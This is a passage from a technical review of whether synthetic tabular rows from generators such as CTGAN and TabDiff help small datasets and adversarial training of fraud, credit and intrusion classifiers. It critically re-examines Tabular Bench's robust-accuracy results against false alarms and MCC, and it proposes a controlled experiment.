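Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but CTGAN's 25 losses are hard to attribute to chance. The diffusion models did better than CTGAN but still lowered accuracy more often than they raised it. This weakens the case that better generators will be enough, although a generator trained on so few rows has little to learn from. TabDiff's results also depended heavily on the table. Its rows raised accuracy in all five settings for one table, from 78.6% to 87.8% with 50 real rows, and lowered it in all five for two others.

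TAP, a method from Zhang, Yang and colleagues, uses the same TabDiff generator but chooses its rows more carefully. It starts from a real row, keeps some columns and regenerates the rest. It rejects rows with impossible categories or out-of-range values. Finally, it adds a batch only if TabPFN, the tabular foundation model, predicts held-out real rows better with the batch in its context.

In tests with 20 to 100 real rows, adding synthetic rows helped in every run with the check for impossible values, but in only 57.3% of runs without it. This seems inconsistent with the finding that repairing broken rules hardly changed usefulness. However, the two checks cover different errors, and a few absurd rows can do more damage when there are only 50 real ones.

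Results from other recent studies are just as mixed. *Synthetic Data Generation for Augmenting Small Samples* (2025) found that, for health data, the benefit depends on the dataset, the generator and the number of rows added, and it recommends trying several generators on each dataset. *Noninvasive H3 K27M screening in pediatric diffuse midline glioma* (2026) used TabDDPM to enlarge a very small table of measurements from children's brain scans. The researchers tried totals from 94 to 800 rows. TabPFN benefited most clearly and performed best with 200 rows.

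*Breaking the Quality-Privacy Tradeoff in Tabular Data Generation via In-Context Learning* (2026) reports the most favourable result. Its generator, DiffICL, uses in-context learning, whereas standard generators learn each table from scratch. Adding 2,500 of its rows to the real training data improved every type of classifier tested. This suggests that a generator trained on other tables can supply information that a small table lacks, much as the ImageNet generator did for TinyImageNet.

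Larger tables don't guarantee a benefit. Simonetto and colleagues tested 50 combinations of network and generator across the phishing and loan datasets without adversarial training. AUC fell in 48 and stayed the same in two. Their loan dataset has 915,000 training rows, so an ordinary classifier probably had little left to gain. Robust accuracy could still improve, since it usually requires far more data.

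### Finding the fault that matters for robustness

Researchers could find out which fault does the most harm by correcting one fault at a time in rows from a generator such as CTGAN and repeating the adversarial training after each correction.

| Fault | Change to the synthetic rows |
|---|---|
| Broken constraints | Repair the rows after generation and leave valid ones alone |
| Wrong class balance | Draw each class in its real proportion |
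| Wrong labels | Relabel the rows with the best classifier trained on real data |
| Copied rows | Replace rows that lie unusually close to a training row |
| Lost links between columns | Shuffle one column within each class, to see how much further damage matters |

The last change makes the fault worse because no simple repair exists. Each version would need several training runs, since tabular networks sometimes collapse. The test should count false alarms as well as successful attacks. Simonetto and colleagues have already released some of the material, synthetic tables generated with and without the constraints enforced.

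Broken constraints may matter less than the violation rates suggest, since Dyrmishi and colleagues' botnet detectors became robust by training on invalid rows generated by PGD. Wrong labels could matter more than they do in ordinary training, because adversarial training teaches the classifier to apply a wrong label not just to the row itself but to every permitted alteration of it, including some that may match real rows.

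## What adversarial training with synthetic tables has achieved

Synthetic rows can make a classifier more robust even when their generator breaks the table's rules or gets its class balance wrong. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from Tabular Bench. In its main result, adversarial training usually scores higher with synthetic rows than without them. However, the score covers only one class, and much of the improvement comes from classifiers simply flagging more rows.

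### How Tabular Bench tests synthetic rows

Simonetto and colleagues used five datasets (phishing, credit, botnet traffic, malware and intensive care) and five neural networks for tables (TabTransformer, TabNet, RLN, STG and VIME). They trained each network on the real rows alone, and again with added rows from each of six sources: the generators WGAN, TableGAN, CTGAN, TVAE and GOGGLE, and Cutmix, which needs no training.

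Cutmix, an image technique adapted for tables, combines two real rows of the same class by taking a random half of the columns from one and the rest from the other. Suppose both rows are repaid loans at 1% a month. One is for 10,000 over 36 months, with an instalment of 332.14, and the other is for 20,000 over 60 months, with an instalment of 444.89. A mixed row might have the second loan's amount and the first loan's term and instalment. Each value comes from a real row and the class is plausible, but a loan of 20,000 over 36 months would need an instalment of 664.29, not 332.14.

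The team made 100 synthetic rows for every real one, or 1,143,000 for the phishing dataset. During training, each batch contained equal numbers of real and synthetic rows, and PGD altered half of each kind. The team then tested the models only on real rows, using the constrained attack CAA.

The benchmark includes real rows in every batch, so it doesn't show whether a synthetic table could replace the original. It also fixes the mix at half real and half synthetic data, whereas image researchers tuned the ratio and often got their best results with a much smaller share of real images.

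The results below leave out the malware dataset, where every network already classified at least 93% of the malicious files correctly under attack without any defence. That high accuracy may partly reflect a weak search for adversarial examples. The dataset has 24,222 columns, and Simonetto and colleagues report that attacking 1,000 files took up to 67 minutes. Testing five networks on each of the other four datasets gives 20 combinations.

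The published scores are averages over five random seeds, but accuracy on unaltered rows doesn't vary between seeds. The seeds evidently changed only the attack, so each setting has only one trained network. Differences of a few points between settings could easily come from chance variation in training.

### The scores

The table gives robust accuracy on the credit data after adversarial training.

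| Rows added | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 63.0% | 10.4% | 12.1% | 0.0% |
| CTGAN | 78.5% | 54.3% | 76.8% | 81.2% | 0.0% |
| TVAE | 66.5% | 64.3% | 66.1% | 67.8% | 0.0% |
| GOGGLE | 60.5% | 32.0% | 53.2% | 68.2% | 100.0% |
| WGAN | 62.8% | 40.2% | 53.0% | 59.7% | 0.0% |
| TableGAN | 56.4% | 47.9% | 53.7% | 60.1% | 11.4% |
| Cutmix | 71.0% | 47.0% | 52.9% | 36.2% | 0.0% |

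The same synthetic rows can help one network and harm another. Rows from CTGAN raise TabTransformer's score by 8.2 points but lower RLN's by 8.7, and rows from GOGGLE cut RLN's score in half. VIME and STG improve with rows from every source, but both start from very low scores.

On the phishing data, the two networks that were already most robust got worse. STG scored 90.0% without added rows, at best 85.6% with them, and 42.7% when Cutmix generated them. TabNet fell from 91.8% to 89.9% at best. The other three improved with the right generator. TabTransformer rose from 56.7% to 66.0% with CTGAN, and GOGGLE raised RLN from 56.2% to 66.1% and VIME from 69.8% to 73.7%.

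Simonetto and colleagues write that adversarial training without added rows was best in only four of the 20 combinations, that no source of added rows won consistently, and that Cutmix was often the best, winning seven. Their detailed results don't match these counts. Training without added rows has the highest robust accuracy in two combinations, both on phishing data, and Cutmix has it in none. The other two wins reported for training without added rows are for TabNet on the credit and intensive care data, where nearly every version of the network failed. CTGAN is missing from the legend of the figure behind the published counts, but excluding it would still give Cutmix only one win.

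CTGAN does best in the detailed results, with the highest score, alone or tied, in 11 of the 20 combinations. In five of those 11, though, the network labels essentially every row as the attacked class.

### How the metric rewards flagging more rows

Robust accuracy in this benchmark counts only rows from the attacked class, so false alarms don't affect it, and a network that assigns every row to that class scores 100%.

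On the botnet data, VIME with adversarial training alone found 95.1% of unaltered botnet connections with a precision of 99.7%, and its robust accuracy was 94.0%. Adding CTGAN's rows raised its robust accuracy to 100% but lowered its precision to 0.7%. That is the share of botnet traffic in the data, so VIME was no more precise than a detector that flags every connection. Someone using it would have to check about 135 flagged connections to find one from a botnet.

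Six of the 20 best scores are exactly 100%, all from networks that flag every or nearly every row. Two of the other best scores, for STG and TabTransformer on botnet data with synthetic rows from TVAE, come with a precision below 2%.

The benchmark also reports the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four kinds of outcome:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

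TP and TN are the counts of correctly flagged and correctly passed rows, FP is the count of false alarms, and FN is the count of misses. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one whose answers are unrelated to the true labels scores 0, no matter how many rows it flags.

CTGAN's 8.2-point gain for TabTransformer on credit looks weaker by this measure. Without an attack, the share of bad loans that the network caught rose from 73.8% to 80.3%, but its MCC fell from 0.233 to 0.212. Out of 1,000 loans, about 201 are bad. The original network catches 148 of them and wrongly flags 357 good loans. Adding CTGAN's rows raises those counts to 161 and 434, which means 13 more bad loans caught and 77 more false alarms.

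To see how much of the robust gain could come from this shift, write robust accuracy as the share of bad loans caught before the attack minus the share lost to the attack. On the rows used for the attack, the figures are

without added rows: 73.9 − 3.6 = 70.3
with CTGAN: 79.5 − 1.0 = 78.5

Of the 8.2-point gain, 5.6 points were already present before any attack. The other 2.6 points come from fewer successful attacks. They may reflect real robustness, but lowering the threshold for flagging a loan would have a similar effect, because the attacker would then have to push the network's score further. Between two thirds and all of the gain could therefore come from the network predicting the attacked class more often.

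Lowering the original network's threshold might have worked slightly better than training with CTGAN's rows. The original network has a higher AUC (0.711 against 0.694), so it ranks loans better overall. If its scores for good and bad loans follow bell curves of equal width, it could catch 80.3% of the bad loans while wrongly flagging about 53% of the good ones, compared with 54% for the version trained with CTGAN's rows.

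STG's results on the same data follow this pattern closely. Its seven versions rank in the same order by robust accuracy as by the share of bad loans they caught before the attack, which ranges from 15.6% to 82.0%. The attack lowers that share by at most 3.5 points. The six augmented versions have similar MCCs, from 0.212 to 0.239, and the CTGAN version has the lowest of the six despite having the best robust accuracy.

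Simonetto and colleagues also found that, on the credit data, accuracy on unaltered rows correlated much more strongly with robust accuracy after adversarial training (0.76) than after ordinary training (0.15). That would follow if most of the adversarially trained networks lose little accuracy under attack and differ mainly in how many loans they flag.

### Gains and losses after counting false alarms

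The next table adds the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless rows that a network flags. It is calculated from the published accuracy and recall. All the networks had adversarial training.

| Data and network | Rows added | Attacked class caught before the attack | False-alarm rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, TabTransformer | None | 73.8% | 45% | 70.3% |
| Credit, TabTransformer | CTGAN | 80.3% | 54% | 78.5% |
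| Credit, VIME | None | 65.7% | 35% | 10.4% |
| Credit, VIME | Cutmix | 57.5% | 29% | 52.9% |
| Phishing, RLN | None | 95.3% | 9% | 56.2% |
| Phishing, RLN | GOGGLE | 93.9% | 9% | 66.1% |
| Phishing, STG | None | 94.3% | 22% | 90.0% |
| Phishing, STG | GOGGLE | 94.1% | 18% | 85.6% |
| Phishing, TabNet | None | 99.4% | 59% | 91.8% |
| Phishing, TabNet | CTGAN | 90.5% | 20% | 89.9% |

With Cutmix, VIME's robust accuracy on credit is 42.5 points higher. This improvement can't come from predicting the attacked class more often, because the model flags fewer loans of both kinds. RLN's gain on phishing also looks real, since synthetic rows from GOGGLE added almost ten points without more false alarms.

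Robust accuracy can also make synthetic rows look worse than they are, as it does for TabNet on phishing. This is one of the two cases counted as harm from synthetic rows, but without them TabNet flags 59% of honest sites. Adding CTGAN's rows lowered its robust accuracy by 1.9 points and cut false alarms by about two thirds, which most users would consider a much better detector. The result for STG is less clear, because robust accuracy fell by 4.4 points and false alarms fell by four.

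VIME's large gain is hard to attribute to the generators. Cutmix did about as well as WGAN, TableGAN and GOGGLE, even though it breaks up relationships between columns. The credit dataset also has 915,000 training rows, so the synthetic rows aren't obviously making up for a shortage of data. Adding them doubles the size of each batch, which may have changed the training by itself. Nobody has tested this by filling the extra half of each batch with a second copy of the real rows.

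On credit, synthetic rows helped much less without adversarial training. RLN's robust accuracy was zero without them and at most 0.5% with them, and TabTransformer's rose from 7.9% to at most 10.1%. This matches the results for images, where extra data helped only in combination with adversarial training. TabNet on phishing is only an apparent exception. Ordinary training with WGAN's rows gave it 95.2% robust accuracy, higher than any of its adversarially trained versions, but the resulting network flags about 77% of legitimate sites as phishing.

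### A test on bank records

Simonetto repeated the study on 1,093,587 records from BGL BNP Paribas, the group's partner bank. The classifier sorts records into accepted and rejected, and the goal of the attack is to get rejected records accepted. GOGGLE needed more computing power than the bank had. The synthetic-data rows in the table show each network's result with the source of synthetic data that gave it the highest robust accuracy.

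| Training | RLN | STG | TabNet | TabTransformer | VIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.3% | 73.0% | 26.2% | 19.2% | 8.1% |
| Ordinary, with synthetic rows | 72.0% | 71.6% | 60.2% | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| Adversarial | 75.5% | 77.4% | 0.8% | 10.5% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial, with synthetic rows | 74.8% | 39.2% | 0.3% | 70.2% | 31.9% |

Adding synthetic rows to adversarial training lowered the score for three of the five networks, even though the best source was chosen afterwards, which favours synthetic rows. The two most robust detectors, STG and RLN, used no synthetic rows. Adversarial training lowered RLN's MCC only slightly, from 0.418 to 0.415.

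TabTransformer's rise of nearly 60 points mostly reflects how poorly it performed without synthetic rows, even before any attack. Its adversarially trained version recognised only 13.6% of the unaltered rejected records, and adding synthetic rows raised that to 72.5%. VIME's gain is more convincing because it recognised about the same share of unaltered records with synthetic rows (74.3%) as without them (72.7%). VIME is thus the only network that gained substantial robustness from added rows on two separate financial datasets.

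The results on the bank's data also show why plain accuracy cannot replace robust accuracy and MCC. Two versions of STG had almost the same accuracy, 66.2% and 66.3%, but the first found 74.6% of the records that should be rejected, while the second, trained adversarially with WGAN's rows, found 11.5%.

### Why some networks collapsed

Some networks in Tabular Bench gave almost every row the same label. Simonetto and colleagues report that on botnet data this happened with every source of added rows under adversarial training, and on credit data only with GOGGLE and WGAN. To find the cause, they compared the loans generated by WGAN with those from TableGAN and CTGAN, which they considered healthy. Statistical tests on the loan amount, term, interest rate, instalment, grade and label found no pattern unique to WGAN. A classifier trained to tell WGAN's loans from TableGAN's did no better than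 guessing. They concluded that no evident property of the generated rows explained the collapse.

The detailed results suggest that they were comparing the wrong things. Their account of where the collapses occurred fits TabNet but not the other four networks. On the botnet data, all four kept an MCC above 0.93 after adversarial training with rows from WGAN, TableGAN or Cutmix. On the credit data, none of the four collapsed with any source. TabNet failed on the credit data even with the supposedly healthy generators, scoring an MCC between 0 and 0.031, so comparing WGAN's rows with those generators' rows could hardly reveal why it collapsed.

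If an MCC below 0.1 counts as a collapse, 44 of the 270 networks collapsed, including 34 of the 54 TabNet networks. Three of those 34 were trained adversarially without synthetic rows, so synthetic rows can't have caused their failures. TabNet's own instability probably contributed to many of the rest.

The ten collapses in other networks have a different pattern. All ten occurred with rows from CTGAN or TVAE, on the two datasets where the attacked class is rare (botnet and intensive care). In every one, the network flagged far too many rows, as one would expect if the synthetic data contained too many examples of the rare class.

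One of the published tests supports this idea. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so for a yes-or-no label it equals the difference between the two shares. For the loan label, the three pairs of generators have values of 0.095, 0.194 and 0.289, which means their shares of bad loans differed by up to 29 percentage points. Simonetto and colleagues note that TableGAN's labels were closer to WGAN's than to CTGAN's, so CTGAN differed most from the other two. If CTGAN produced the largest share of bad loans, as the behaviour of the networks trained on its rows suggests, they made up at least 29% of its output, compared with 20% of the real data.

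Many of the collapsed networks still ranked rows well. After adversarial training with CTGAN's rows, TabNet had an AUC of 0.977 on botnet data, although it flagged almost every row. The researchers chose training settings by AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, so they had no reason to reject such a network. A new threshold would probably have fixed it, but wouldn't have helped VIME on the intensive-care data, where VIME's AUC with CTGAN's rows was 0.482, slightly worse than guessing.

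### Later work on fraud and intrusion detection

Recent studies have improved the testing more than the training. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested fraud and credit detectors on four public datasets, including the Lending Club loans. They ran the same attack in three ways: ignoring the domain constraints, ignoring them and then discarding invalid rows, and enforcing them during the attack while blocking changes to columns the attacker can't control.

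The choice made an enormous difference. On the loans, discarding invalid rows left an average of 3.7 successful adversarial examples. Enforcing the constraints during the attack, with the same limit on changes, produced 2,832.3. A defence tested by the first method would look almost perfect whatever its training data. (Tabular Bench already enforces constraints during its attack.)

Adversarial training was the most effective defence that Zeng and colleagues tested, ahead of clipping extreme values and averaging several models, but they didn't use synthetic rows. Their main measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, would have revealed the failure of the botnet detectors that flag everything. It averages precision over all thresholds, so a detector that can't rank rows scores about the share of the rare class, which is 0.7% in the botnet data.

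*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) introduces another testing tool, AURORA, which accounts for the quality of adversarial rows when measuring how far an attack had to move them.

In intrusion detection, researchers have used GANs to enlarge training sets or to produce test attacks, but rarely for both. Basuki and Kurniasih's *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses one GAN for both, trained to produce rows near the boundary between real and generated traffic. It adds 14,662 generated rows, all in three rare attack classes, to 645,245 training rows. Ordinary accuracy improved usefully, with the average F1 over the eight classes rising from 82.96% to 86.50% and F1 for web attacks rising from 29% to 61%.

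The robustness results are much less informative because the "adversarial" test rows came from the same GAN as the rows added to the augmented classifiers' training data. Classifiers trained without the GAN's rows failed completely on these test rows, while the augmented ones did better on them than on real traffic. This shows that the augmented classifiers had learned to recognise this generator's output, but not that they could withstand an attacker who searches for the worst change to a real connection.

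The same study shows how little a generator can do with very few examples. One class had only 29 training rows, and the GAN's output was so unlike them that Basuki and Kurniasih used slight random noise instead in one version of the experiment. The noisy rows scored far better on similarity, but near-copies of the real rows would also score well while adding little variety.

*Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) uses a fairer design. It supplements the training set with altered traffic from a GAN and from FGSM, a one-step gradient attack, and also tests classifiers trained on one kind against the other. The GAN's traffic was much harder to classify. A decision tree's F1 was 78.0% on unmodified traffic and 64.1% on the GAN's, but 78.8% on FGSM's, so resisting the FGSM samples would be very little evidence of robustness.

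Another option is to use the classifier itself to make training rows. *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (2025) contrasts this with CTGAN and TVAE, which learn only from the data and ignore where the classifier is weak. Its Random Distribution Shuffle Attack finds rows that fool the classifier and adds them to the training set with corrected labels. This is closer to the inner attack of adversarial training than to a new supply of data, so it could be combined with generators such as CTGAN and TVAE.

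Fraud detection poses a further difficulty because fraud often shows up in patterns across many rows, such as a burst of payments within minutes or several accounts sharing a device. Benchmarks of single rows cannot reveal whether a generator preserves these patterns. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (2026) finds that synthetic tables lose them, and notes that nobody has yet tested diffusion models for this. A generator could produce believable payments and still leave out what a fraud detector most needs to learn. For network traffic, the review *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) states that synthetic data cannot replace real data, though it considers synthetic data useful for training on rare attacks.

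### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains a tabular classifier adversarially on synthetic rows alone, and none uses rows from a diffusion model in adversarial training. The credit dataset is large enough to test both. A researcher could train every generator on 10,000 of its 915,000 training rows, as if no others were available, and keep the rest in reserve. Five training sets would then be enough to test both approaches.

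| Training set | What it would show |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real rows | The baseline |
| The same rows, with a second copy where synthetic rows would go | Whether larger batches help by themselves |
| Synthetic rows only | Whether they can replace the original table |
| The 10,000 real rows plus synthetic rows | Whether they help as a supplement |
| The 10,000 real rows plus the reserve | How much extra real data would help |

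The test with extra real data should be run first. Carmon and colleagues showed that extra real photographs improve robustness before anyone succeeded with generated ones, but Tabular Bench has no such test for tables. If training on 900,000 extra real loans barely improves robust accuracy, better generators would help little on this dataset. If the gain is large, it can serve as the target for each generator.

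The generators should include TabDDPM, TabSyn and TabDiff, with CTGAN for comparison with earlier work. The test should also include Cutmix and SMOTE, because a diffusion model that can't beat them isn't worth using. The number of synthetic rows should vary from one to at least 100 per real row. Measuring robust accuracy throughout training would show whether tabular networks suffer from robust overfitting, the problem that generated images solved. If they don't, one of the main reasons to expect synthetic tables to help doesn't apply.

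To control for class balance, each generator should produce good and bad loans in their real proportions, and each trained network should get its own threshold, chosen on real validation rows so that all the networks wrongly flag the same share of good loans. Robust accuracy could then no longer rise just because a network flags more loans. The attack has to target the new threshold, and its search should run until further steps find no new adversarial rows.

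Every setting also needs several independent training runs, because TabNet often collapsed. Simonetto and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark has no adaptive attacks, which adjust to the particular defence, so the test should include at least one.

Choosing the final network on real validation rows matters most when the network is trained only on synthetic rows. In an experiment with images, *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) trained a classifier on correctly labelled synthetic pictures and deliberately mislabelled real ones. The classifier did well on new synthetic pictures but badly on real ones, so a test on synthetic pictures alone would have missed the problem. Similarly, if a hospital released only a synthetic version of its records, outsiders could train a classifier on it, but the hospital would have to run the final robustness test itself, on real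 patients' records.
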